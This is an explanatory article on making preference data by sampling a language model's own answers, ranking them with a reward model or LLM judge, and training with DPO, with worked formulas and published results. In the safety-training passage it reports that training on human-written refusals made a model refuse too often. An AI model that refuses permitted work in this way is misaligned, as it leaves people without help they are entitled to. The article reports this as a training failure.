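# Ranking a policy's own sampled responses with a reward model to make preference data

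## The procedure from prompt to preference pair

Ranking a language model's own sampled responses is a technique used in the later stages of its training. The model answers each prompt several times, and a reward model, which stays fixed throughout, scores the answers. The scores determine which answers count as better or worse. The language model then trains on these comparisons, which makes it more likely to give answers like the better ones and less likely to give answers like the worse ones. People choose the prompts and the reward model, but nobody compares the answers by hand.

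Preference training follows two earlier stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text instead of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the stages after pretraining, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts with finished responses, again token by token, until it reliably responds with an answer. Preference training then adds examples of what to avoid, which SFT data lack.

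### Policies, preference pairs and reward models

The "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. Sampling a response means drawing one from this distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses.

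A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one marked chosen ($y_w$) and the other rejected ($y_l$). It records only which response ranked higher, not by how much.

The fixed model that does the scoring is the rater, and it comes in two kinds. An LLM judge is a general language model that works from written grading instructions and gives its verdict in text, often as a mark out of ten. A reward model gives a bare number, and it gets there by training on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: take the SFT model, add a linear layer on top of the final one so that the network puts out a single number $r(x,y)$, and fit that number to comparisons that people have made. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that ties the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ of two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$,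 to the probability that the first beats the second:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two gives 88%. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

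averaged over the pairs in the data. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and grows when the order comes out wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every response to one prompt doesn't change it. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A developer therefore can't conclude from a score of 4.1 for a poem and 2.3 for a proof that the poem is better. A reward model's scores are meaningful only as differences between responses to the same prompt, which is all a preference pair needs. An LLM judge's scores are a partial exception because they refer to a written scale that is the same for every prompt, though the judge may not follow it consistently.

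### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the loss that most often turns such pairs into training. Its derivation starts from the goal that developers already pursued with reinforcement learning, which is to earn high reward without drifting far from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. A small $\beta$ makes drift cheap. The problem has an exact solution:

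$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-reward response ends up about 7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the reference policy would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is far above the rest, so the optimal policy mostly shifts probability among responses that the model could already give.

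Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences within a prompt, and so the term cancels. Write $\Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the change in a response's log-probability under the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. Putting $\beta\Delta$ in place of the reward in the reward-model loss yields a loss on the policy itself:

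$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The term $\Delta(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, $\Delta(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected response, and $\beta$ scales both. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so both terms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. Each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, more strongly for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. However, the loss depends only on how far $\Delta(y_w)$ exceeds $\Delta(y_l)$, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with the probability of the rejected response falling further.

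The reward model's scores only determine which response is labeled chosen and which rejected, so the loss doesn't reflect the size of the difference between them. This affects how literally the exact solution can be taken. Its derivation assumes that labels vary according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a response with a one-point lead still loses 27% of the time. A frozen reward model that always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen instead gives the same order every time, and widening the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses always lowers the loss. How far the policy moves then depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, as well as on what the reward model measured.

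### The steps in order

With these parts the whole procedure is short.

1. Start from an SFT model. Keep a frozen copy as the reference policy and collect a set of prompts.
2. For each prompt, sample N responses from the policy. These form the candidate set.
3. Give each candidate to the rater along with its prompt, and record the score.
4. Mark the highest-scoring candidate as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Drop the prompt if all scores tie, or if the margin (the difference between the two scores) is below a set minimum.
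5. Train the policy on all the pairs with the DPO loss.
6. Stop, or return to step 2 and sample again from the updated policy. One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a round.

Published versions differ mainly in the numbers. *IPO* (2025) samples four responses per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest. *BEACON* (2025) repeats the procedure, each time sampling 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and scoring them with a fixed Skywork reward model. It leaves out any prompt whose 16 scores are identical. Pairing the highest score with the lowest is a convention, and the loss can be computed on any other pairing. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks seven points from each prompt's spread of scores, forms all 21 possible pairings, and trains a separate policy on each to see which works best.

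### What the procedure is not

The most similar procedure has people, rather than an automatic rater, compare the policy's own samples, so the data match the policy equally well. Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO this way, drawing two responses from the reference policy and asking people which is better. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) did this with a 7-billion-parameter SFT model. It sampled several responses to each request, kept the two that differed most, and had human assessors choose between them, which gave about 11,000 pairs. After DPO, the trained model beat the original by 64 to 36 in a side-by-side comparison.

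Developers can also use an automatic rater on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains responses from a range of models, rated by a strong model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of 14 existing datasets, which included human comparisons, Reddit votes and synthetic data. UltraFeedback gave the best result, raising the average score across their benchmarks from 56.8 to 61.0. But with ready-made data, the policy trains on text that it may never produce itself, and the data may not include the errors it does make.

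Reinforcement learning shares the first three steps but differs at the fourth. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the size of the score directly affects the next update, with no pairing step. The updated policy then generates new responses, so the samples stay current, whereas DPO trains on a fixed file prepared beforehand.

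The literature often describes two simpler uses of the same scores. Rejection sampling keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt and uses it for supervised fine-tuning, with no rejected examples. Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring response to the user and involves no training. Results from either method are evidence of the reward model's quality, but weaker evidence of what happens to a policy trained on both high-ranked and low-ranked responses.

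### A complete example: LLM-jp-4

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, October 2026) describes one full run in unusual detail. It covers two open Japanese language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, of which about 4 billion are active per token. Post-training consisted of SFT and then DPO, without reinforcement learning.

Most prompts were a random sample of the SFT data, and the only new source was a set of safety-related instructions. Each SFT model answered each prompt four times at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and top-p 0.95, which cuts off the least likely tokens. The 8B and 32B models each had a separate dataset, built from their own answers.

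The LLM judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For most data, it wrote a short justification and then gave a helpfulness score from 1 to 10. Its instructions were to judge mainly the final answer, not to penalize short reasoning, and to lower the score for repetition. Responses to safety prompts had a separate scale from 1 to 5, and any response with an unsafe passage had to receive a 1 or 2.

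The highest mark became chosen and the lowest rejected, subject to these conditions:

| | Helpfulness data | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Highest mark must be | above 6 | above 3 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | at least 2 | at least 1 |
| Ratio of token lengths | at most 1.5 | at most 1.5 |

If four responses to a helpfulness prompt score 9, 7, 7 and 4, the procedure pairs the 9 as chosen with the 4 as rejected, provided that neither is more than one and a half times as long as the other. Scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2 yield no pairs because even the best response is too weak to use as a good example. Scores of 8, 8, 7 and 7 also yield none because the best and worst differ by only one point. With scores of 8, 8, 5 and 5, the procedure picks one of the 8s at random, using a fixed seed. It can use up to two of the lowest-scoring responses as rejected, so one prompt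 can give two pairs.

Requiring the top score to be above 6 only makes sense because the rater is a judge with a written scale. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero across prompts, so "above 6" would mean something different for each one. The safety rule can produce pairs in which neither response contains a violation. A 5 against a 4 qualifies as a safety pair, but a 4 on the judge's scale already means that the response is safe, with minor faults of some other kind.

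This left 154,561 pairs for the 8B model and 144,131 for the 32B model. Safety pairs make up less than 1% of each set (1,193 and 1,327, summed from the published counts). Liu and colleagues then trained for two epochs with $\beta = 0.5$ and the SFT model as reference. Their recipe is good evidence of how a developer carries out the procedure, but it doesn't show how much this stage added, because they publish scores only for the finished models and not for the SFT models before DPO.

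### Where the method came from

Sampling from the policy is the oldest part of the procedure. It was already part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pipeline that researchers settled on for language models between 2019 and 2022. In RLHF, the SFT model generated pairs of answers and people compared them. Researchers then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used PPO to train the policy against it. Later changes replaced the human comparisons and the reinforcement learning, which led to the present procedure.

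The best-known source of the first change is *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. A language model compared answers using written principles, and crowdworkers rated the resulting model at least as good as one trained on human harm labels. The method still used reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, other developers were using reward-model scores to pick a model's best answers for fine-tuning; Lambert lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 among the projects that did so. The second change came in the spring of 2023, with *RRHF* (2023) in April, which aligns a model by ranking responses, and DPO in May. DPO's inventors had human labels in mind, but the loss does not depend on who made the comparison. By 2025 the combination was common enough that *IPO* treats reward-model scoring of sampled answers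 as the standard pipeline to test a new idea against.

### Why developers use it, and what they take on trust

The plainest reason to use a model instead of human annotators is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that labeling a pair of Reddit summaries costs $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a human. At those rates, labeling as many pairs as the 8B LLM-jp-4 set contains would cost roughly $9,000 with a model and $104,000 with people. These 2023 estimates are for short texts and exclude the cost of training annotators and setting up the rater. But the gap is more than tenfold, so the model would still be cheaper even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

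Another reason to use the policy's own samples is that the training data then matches what the policy writes. DPO moves probability between the two responses in a pair, and if the policy would write neither, much of the training goes toward responses it would never produce. Lambert reports that open recipes from around November 2024, such as Tülu 3, supported the view that some responses needed to come from the model being trained. In 2025, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 developers instead took the chosen responses from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a tiny one, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than who wrote it. The case for using the policy's own samples is reasonable but still disputed.

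DPO is also more convenient, because it needs no reward model in memory during training and no fresh sampling between updates. The evidence on performance slightly favors PPO, which Ivison and colleagues found to be ahead by 0.7 points on average when both methods started from the same data. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish model, describes trying PPO with the team's own reward model, seeing no gain over DPO, and using the reward model to filter preference pairs. Many teams will accept a small deficit that does not always appear in exchange for a simpler system.

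The tradeoff is that developers rely on the AI rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the substitution as replacing the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that an AI system does. The survey treats two questions as key: how closely the second probability tracks the first, and how the AI system's bias affects the trained model. Results on summarisation and dialogue suggest that AI raters can do as well as people, but those results are for particular tasks and raters.

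Human labellers also make mistakes, but many of those are scattered, and a large dataset averages them out. A frozen rater's mistakes tend to be systematic. If it overvalues long answers, it does so on prompt after prompt, and DPO cannot distinguish that bias from a real difference in quality. Lambert lists length bias and a preference for text that resembles its own as known faults of GPT-4 in this role. The LLM-jp-4 recipe guards against the first with its length limit. The second is harder to rule out there, because gpt-oss-120b also wrote most of the answers used to train the SFT models, so a candidate may score highly partly because it sounds like its grader. None of the six steps compares the rater's ranking with a person's, so a developer who wants that check has to add it.

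## Sampling candidate responses from the policy

A rater can only choose among the responses it receives. If the best of four sampled answers is mediocre, it becomes the chosen response, however accurate the rater is. If all four answers are nearly the same, a preference pair made from them provides almost no training signal. The developer influences both outcomes before scoring by choosing the prompts, checkpoint, number of samples and temperature.

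### Prompts and checkpoint

Many developers reuse prompts from supervised fine-tuning, as the LLM-jp-4 team mostly did. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes narrowing that pool by task, with responses sampled and scored for writing prompts but instruction-following pairs built by hand. In its developers' experience, preference training helps most where a grader can tell a better answer from a worse one but can't list in advance what a good answer must contain.

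A useful prompt is one that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Suppose each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that N samples include at least one correct and one incorrect answer is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, the chance that four samples include both a correct and an incorrect response is 87.5% for $p = 0.5$, 34% for $p = 0.1$ or $p = 0.9$, and 4% for $p = 0.01$. Easy prompts therefore waste as much sampling as hard ones.

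Developers usually sample candidates from the SFT model, so the candidates match what the policy writes when training starts. The match weakens as training changes the policy, so some developers sample again after each update.

### How many samples, and how varied

Sampling more responses per prompt raises the chosen response's expected score, but with diminishing returns. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 responses is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. A larger set also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a response, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one can work worse as the set grows.

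Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, tested how much the number of samples per post matters on Reddit summaries. They trained one policy on pairs from 8 samples per post and another on pairs from 64, matching the samples at random in both cases. An LLM judge preferred the first policy's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries 68.5% of the time, and the second policy's 68.8% of the time, so the extra samples made almost no difference with random pairing. The figure rose to 71.1% when they instead paired the 64 samples through a knockout tournament, which made high-scoring summaries appear in more pairs.

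Temperature controls how much the samples differ. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 makes them 88% and 12%, while 1.3 makes them 74% and 26%. Low temperatures produce near-copies, and high ones produce errors that the policy would rarely make in normal use. LLM-jp-4 used a temperature of 1.0, and several of the experiments below used 0.7. Samples at 0.7 are slightly more typical than samples from the policy's unmodified distribution, so they are only approximately the policy's own.

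The DPO loss shows why near-copies are a problem. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the gradient for a pair is proportional to

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

If both responses open with the same 200 tokens, the log-probability terms for those tokens are identical and cancel in the loss, so only the text from the first difference onward contributes. This is ideal when the first difference is a wrong step in a calculation. But if one response just uses "however" where the other uses "but", the reward model's preference is probably noise, which the policy still learns from.

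### Why the policy's own responses help

Training on the policy's own responses targets mistakes it actually makes. If a mistake appears in 30% of its answers, making that mistake less likely can improve many of them.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, give a more formal argument. Write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the policy's probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to each and find that

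$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^-} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

When the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability as to the chosen one's. Training then mostly lowers the probability of bad responses instead of raising the probability of good ones, and the freed probability moves to responses that appear in the data as neither chosen nor rejected. A rejected response sampled from the policy itself starts out more likely, so training reaches this stage later. The argument has a gap because the two sensitivities are equal when measured per unit of log-probability, which is closer to what a language model's parameters control. But when Yan and colleagues trained real models, the rejected responses lost probability most slowly if both responses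 in the pair came from the policy, as the argument predicts.

The same experiment compared four sources of data on mathematics problems, with two Baichuan2 models as policies. To make data from its own samples, the policy wrote eight answers per problem, and GPT-4, which was given the standard solution, picked the best and the worst. In the outside data, the chosen response was the dataset's solution and the rejected one was an answer from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The figures are the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

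| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B policy | 33B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Outside | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Outside | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Training on the policy's own samples gave the best results on both models. With outside data, the smaller model did worse than with no preference training, while the larger model came within a point of its own-sample result. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because textbook solutions also differ from a model's answers in style and length. A policy can learn to tell the two apart by these differences without learning any mathematics.

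Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, used artificial tasks with a known true reward to test when fresh samples matter. In one task, shorter responses earned higher rewards, so the starting policy rarely gave the best responses. In another, the reward peaked at the average length in the data, about 203, which the policy already produced often. Sampling more frequently from the current policy sped up reinforcement learning and related methods in the first task and made little difference in the second. DPO on freshly sampled and ranked responses likewise beat DPO on fixed data when the best responses were far from the starting policy, but all methods did about equally well when the best responses were close to it.

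This is consistent with the limit on what sampling can find, because the researchers in these experiments kept sampling from the policy as it changed. Each batch contained slightly shorter responses than the last. A developer who samples only once gets only the first step of that process.

More recent work also suggests that a policy gains more from its own responses than from another model's. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, repeated its full pipeline for the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM with responses from the 3-billion-parameter aya model, keeping everything else fixed. The gains reached at most 1.7 points and were often flat or slightly negative, whereas EuroLLM had come out ahead in 10 of 14 settings with its own responses. The paper attributes the gap to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. The aya responses were good enough to improve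 aya itself, which came out ahead in 11 of 14 settings. However, aya is the smaller model, and a test with responses from a stronger outside model would be more convincing.

In safety training, the Index SLM developers compared two kinds of chosen response to unsafe requests, refusals written by people and refusals that the SFT model produced when a system prompt told it to refuse. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned the wording low probability, and training toward them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training toward the model's own refusals had neither effect. Changing the prompt is also a way around the ceiling, because it can bring out responses that the policy is able to write but seldom does.

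### When other models' responses do as well or better

The best-controlled comparison had mixed results. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with DPO, varying only whether the responses were sampled from the model itself or taken from UltraFeedback. The same reward model labeled both kinds. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own samples instead of UltraFeedback responses raised its win rate by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but lowered it by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. The smaller differences could be due to chance, because each category is only part of AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 prompts.

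Their mixture, which draws from each source with equal probability, did better than either alone. The total number of pairs stayed the same. These are win rates on the whole test, adjusted for length:

| Policy | Outside only | Own only | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |

Li and Khashabi suggest that the outside responses add variety, since samples from one policy often begin the same way. That fits the pattern across tasks. On a mathematics problem, which has one right answer, the policy needs to stop making its own errors, whereas it may be able to produce only a few of the many kinds of good story.

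The starting policy matters too. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found a policy's own samples three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It attributes the difference to two stages of alignment. Until a policy has picked up the preferences, it needs diverse examples, and after that it needs high-quality ones. This is plausible because a policy that rarely writes a good answer can't supply good chosen responses in a single pass. A developer unsure of the stage can start with a mixture of the policy's own samples and fixed data, which did best on both models that Li and Khashabi tried.

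### Statistical rejection sampling

Plain sampling draws responses from the SFT model, but DPO is meant to estimate the optimal policy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that the preference pairs should come from the optimal policy instead. Because nobody can sample from it directly, their method, RSO, approximates it by drawing many responses from the SFT model and discarding most of the low-scoring ones at random.

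The target is the exact solution from the previous section, with the SFT model as the reference policy and the rater's score as the reward. A response should therefore appear $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$ times as often as it does under the SFT model. To turn this ratio into a probability, RSO divides it by the largest ratio among the candidates, which belongs to the highest score $r_{\max}$. The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving

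$$P(\text{accept}) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

With $r_{\max} = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a response that scores 2 always passes. The pass rate falls to 37% for a score of 1.5, 13.5% for a score of 1, and less than 2% for a score of 0. Liu and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt and repeated the test until they had accepted 8. They removed each accepted response from the pool and recomputed $r_{\max}$ after every pass through the pool. They then formed four pairs from the 8 responses, and the rater labeled the better response in each. This mostly compares good responses with other good ones, unlike pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

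The coefficient $\beta$ controls how much RSO relies on the reward model when selecting responses. As $\beta$ approaches zero, RSO keeps only the highest-scoring responses, and as it grows, RSO accepts more of them until it amounts to plain sampling. A $\beta$ of 0.5 scored best among the values tested (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), but the scores came from the same reward model that had selected the data.

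If the rater's scores are wrong, RSO samples from the wrong distribution. For example, if the rater scores a response one point too high and the response still isn't the top candidate, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the response's chance of acceptance is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times what it should be. The same rater then labels the pairs, so one mistake can affect both the sampling and the labels. Such errors are a real concern because the rater used here matched human preferences on only 73% of held-out summary comparisons and 70% of dialogue comparisons.

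Even so, people liked the results. Shown three anonymous outputs side by side, human raters picked the best one as follows, with ties making up the rest:

| Training data for DPO | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labeled pairs | 21% | 15% |
| Plain own samples, labeled by the rater | 10% | 22% |
| RSO samples, labeled by the rater | 48% | 31% |

Plain samples from the policy are not always better than existing pairs. On summaries they did worse, although they had scored higher on the automatic measures. The existing pairs had human labels, so the result might reflect better labels rather than better responses. The benefit of RSO may also depend on the size of the policy. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, RSO's win rate under an LLM judge was 3.5 points higher than that of plain samples on dialogue, but only 0.4 points higher on summaries.

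### Adaptive stopping and the cost of sampling

With a fixed N, every prompt gets the same number of responses. *BEACON* varies the number by prompt. It draws three responses, then decides after each sample whether to draw another. To decide, it fits a normal distribution to the scores so far and estimates how much one more response would raise the best score. It stops when the expected gain falls below a threshold that the user sets. Sampling is more likely to continue when the scores are widely spread, and more likely to stop when the best score is far above the average.

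The main saving, of up to 80%, was measured in best-of-N selection, with no training. Using Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, the method averaged 6.5 samples where best-of-N used 32, and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.0%. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it averaged 15.8 samples.

To make preference data, the researchers compared adaptive sampling of between 3 and 16 responses per prompt with a fixed 16 over seven rounds of DPO. Accuracy was similar, and the average number of adaptive samples fell during training. However, the comparison was uneven because the researchers used the answer key to adjust the reward model's scores only in the adaptive arm, doubling a positive score for a correct answer and halving it for a wrong one. This gave the adaptive arm better labels, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy from drawing fewer samples. The stopping rule is also based only on finding a better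 best response, although a preference pair needs a useful bad response too.

The possible savings are large in absolute terms. Take 50,000 prompts, 16 samples per prompt and 500 tokens per response:

$$50{,}000 \times 16 \times 500 = 400 \text{ million tokens}$$

Sampling 16 responses per prompt produces 800,000 responses totaling 400 million tokens, which takes about 11 hours on hardware that generates 10,000 tokens per second. Four samples per prompt would take just under 3 hours, and 64 would take 44. If adaptive stopping reduced the average from 16 to 8, it would save about five and a half hours. The rater must also process all 800,000 responses. A reward model does this quickly because it reads each response in one pass, but an LLM judge that writes a 100-token justification for each response adds 80 million generated tokens. With one pair per prompt, each training epoch uses only 50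 million of the 400 million sampled tokens.

Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time, even with 64 samples. They worked with short texts and could spread the sampling over many servers. Long reasoning answers would change that proportion considerably.

### Checks before rating

Rating exact duplicates takes compute and adds no information. They are the easiest problem to fix, and RSO's sampling procedure excludes them from the start. Detecting near-duplicates requires a similarity measure, such as the share of overlapping word sequences. If most prompts yield near-duplicates, raising the temperature works better than increasing N.

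Truncated responses do more damage. BEACON's experiments capped generation at 2,048 tokens, so a proof that needs 2,500 would stop before its conclusion. A rater will probably score it low, and DPO then lowers the probability of reasoning that may have been sound. If the truncated proof becomes the chosen response instead, DPO trains the policy to give answers with no ending. The developer can find truncated responses by checking for a missing end-of-response token, then either raise the limit or drop those responses.

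Prompts on which every candidate succeeds or every candidate fails are harder to spot. In mathematics and code, they can be identified with an answer key or a set of tests. Yan and colleagues removed such prompts and kept 5,826 pairs from a training set of 7,500 problems, losing roughly one in five. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, and a reward model's scores can't show that all eight answers are bad, though an LLM judge's marks can at least indicate that the set is poor.

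The developer can drop a prompt when every sampled answer is correct. If every answer is wrong, more sampling sometimes helps, but slowly. For prompts where the policy succeeds 1% of the time, 16 samples include a correct answer in 15% of cases, and 64 samples in 47%.

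## Choosing a rater and testing it on the policy's own samples

The developer needs a rater to rank each prompt's candidate responses. Public benchmarks compare dozens of raters, and the developer can use them to draw up a shortlist, then test the shortlisted raters on the policy's own samples. This is safer than picking the rater with the highest benchmark score, which works fairly well for best-of-N selection but less well for training. Benchmarks consist mostly of other models' responses, and the quality of the trained policy depends on more than how many comparisons the rater gets right.

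### Scores, marks and verdicts

An LLM judge can mark single responses, or it can compare two and name the better one. Some developers train a model specifically for comparison. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to compare responses in four written steps. The model lists the differences and separates the important ones from those that are only in length or formatting, turns the important ones into criteria, checks both responses against each criterion, and names a winner.

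For a candidate set of 16 responses, the options compare as follows:

| | Reward model | Judge that marks each response | Judge that compares pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per prompt | 16 | 16 | 120 for all pairs, 22 for the best and worst only |
| Text to generate | None | A mark, often with reasons | A verdict, often with reasons |
| Exact ties | Rare | Common | Only if the instructions allow them |
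| Sensitive to which response comes first | No | No | Possibly |

The 22 comparisons come from splitting the 16 responses into 8 pairs, then running one knockout among the 8 winners and another among the 8 losers. At 500 generated tokens per comparison, 50,000 prompts take 550 million tokens, more than the 400 million needed to sample the candidates in the previous section's example. Comparing all pairs would take 3 billion. The knockouts also rely on consistent verdicts. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves the set with no best response and can't happen with numerical scores.

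Order effects are another problem specific to pairwise judging, since a judge may favour whichever response comes first. Shuffling the order requires no extra judge calls and turns a constant bias into random noise. Running each comparison in both orders doubles the number of calls, but it shows which verdicts flip, and the developer can treat those as ties.

In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), judges that marked four responses separately from 1 to 10 often gave several the same mark. One remedy for these ties is a finer scale. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that marks each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. It ranks the responses by the average of the four marks, which has 17 possible values instead of 5. Another remedy is to average the possible marks, weighted by the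 probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives an 8 a probability of 60% and a 7 a probability of 40%, the response gets 7.6.

However, some ties are correct. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a color of the rainbow, and a reward model that scores one well above the other creates a false preference. RewardBench 2 includes 102 questions that have several equally good answers. To do well on them, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups must exceed the spread among the correct answers. This matters for a policy's own samples because many of them will be equally good.

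Neither reward models nor judges are consistently more accurate. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, had the highest average, 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Gemini did better on mathematics, by 89.8% to 77.6%, but much worse at spotting off-topic answers, by 80.5% to 98.4%. On another benchmark, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o as a judge scored slightly higher than the best reward model. *RMB* also found that longer and more complex grading criteria tended to make judges less accurate. Asking for reasoning before the verdict helped an 8-billion-parameter judge substantially but made little difference to larger ones.

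### Ratings against true/false judgments

The format of a judge's answers can affect the trained policy even when it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria for a good answer. The judge marked each criterion as true or false in one arm, and rated how well the response met each criterion from 0 to 10 in the other. The reward was a weighted sum over the criteria.

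The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policies were small, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. The training judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger gpt-oss-20b, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained policies.

Ratings produced a better policy than true/false judgments in 10 of 16 comparisons. That alone is weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 flips about 23% of the time. The result is clearer for gpt-oss-20b, where ratings did better in 7 of 8 comparisons, though most of the gains were small. The largest gain was on a set of research questions, where the 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.589 with ratings and 0.557 with true/false judgments.

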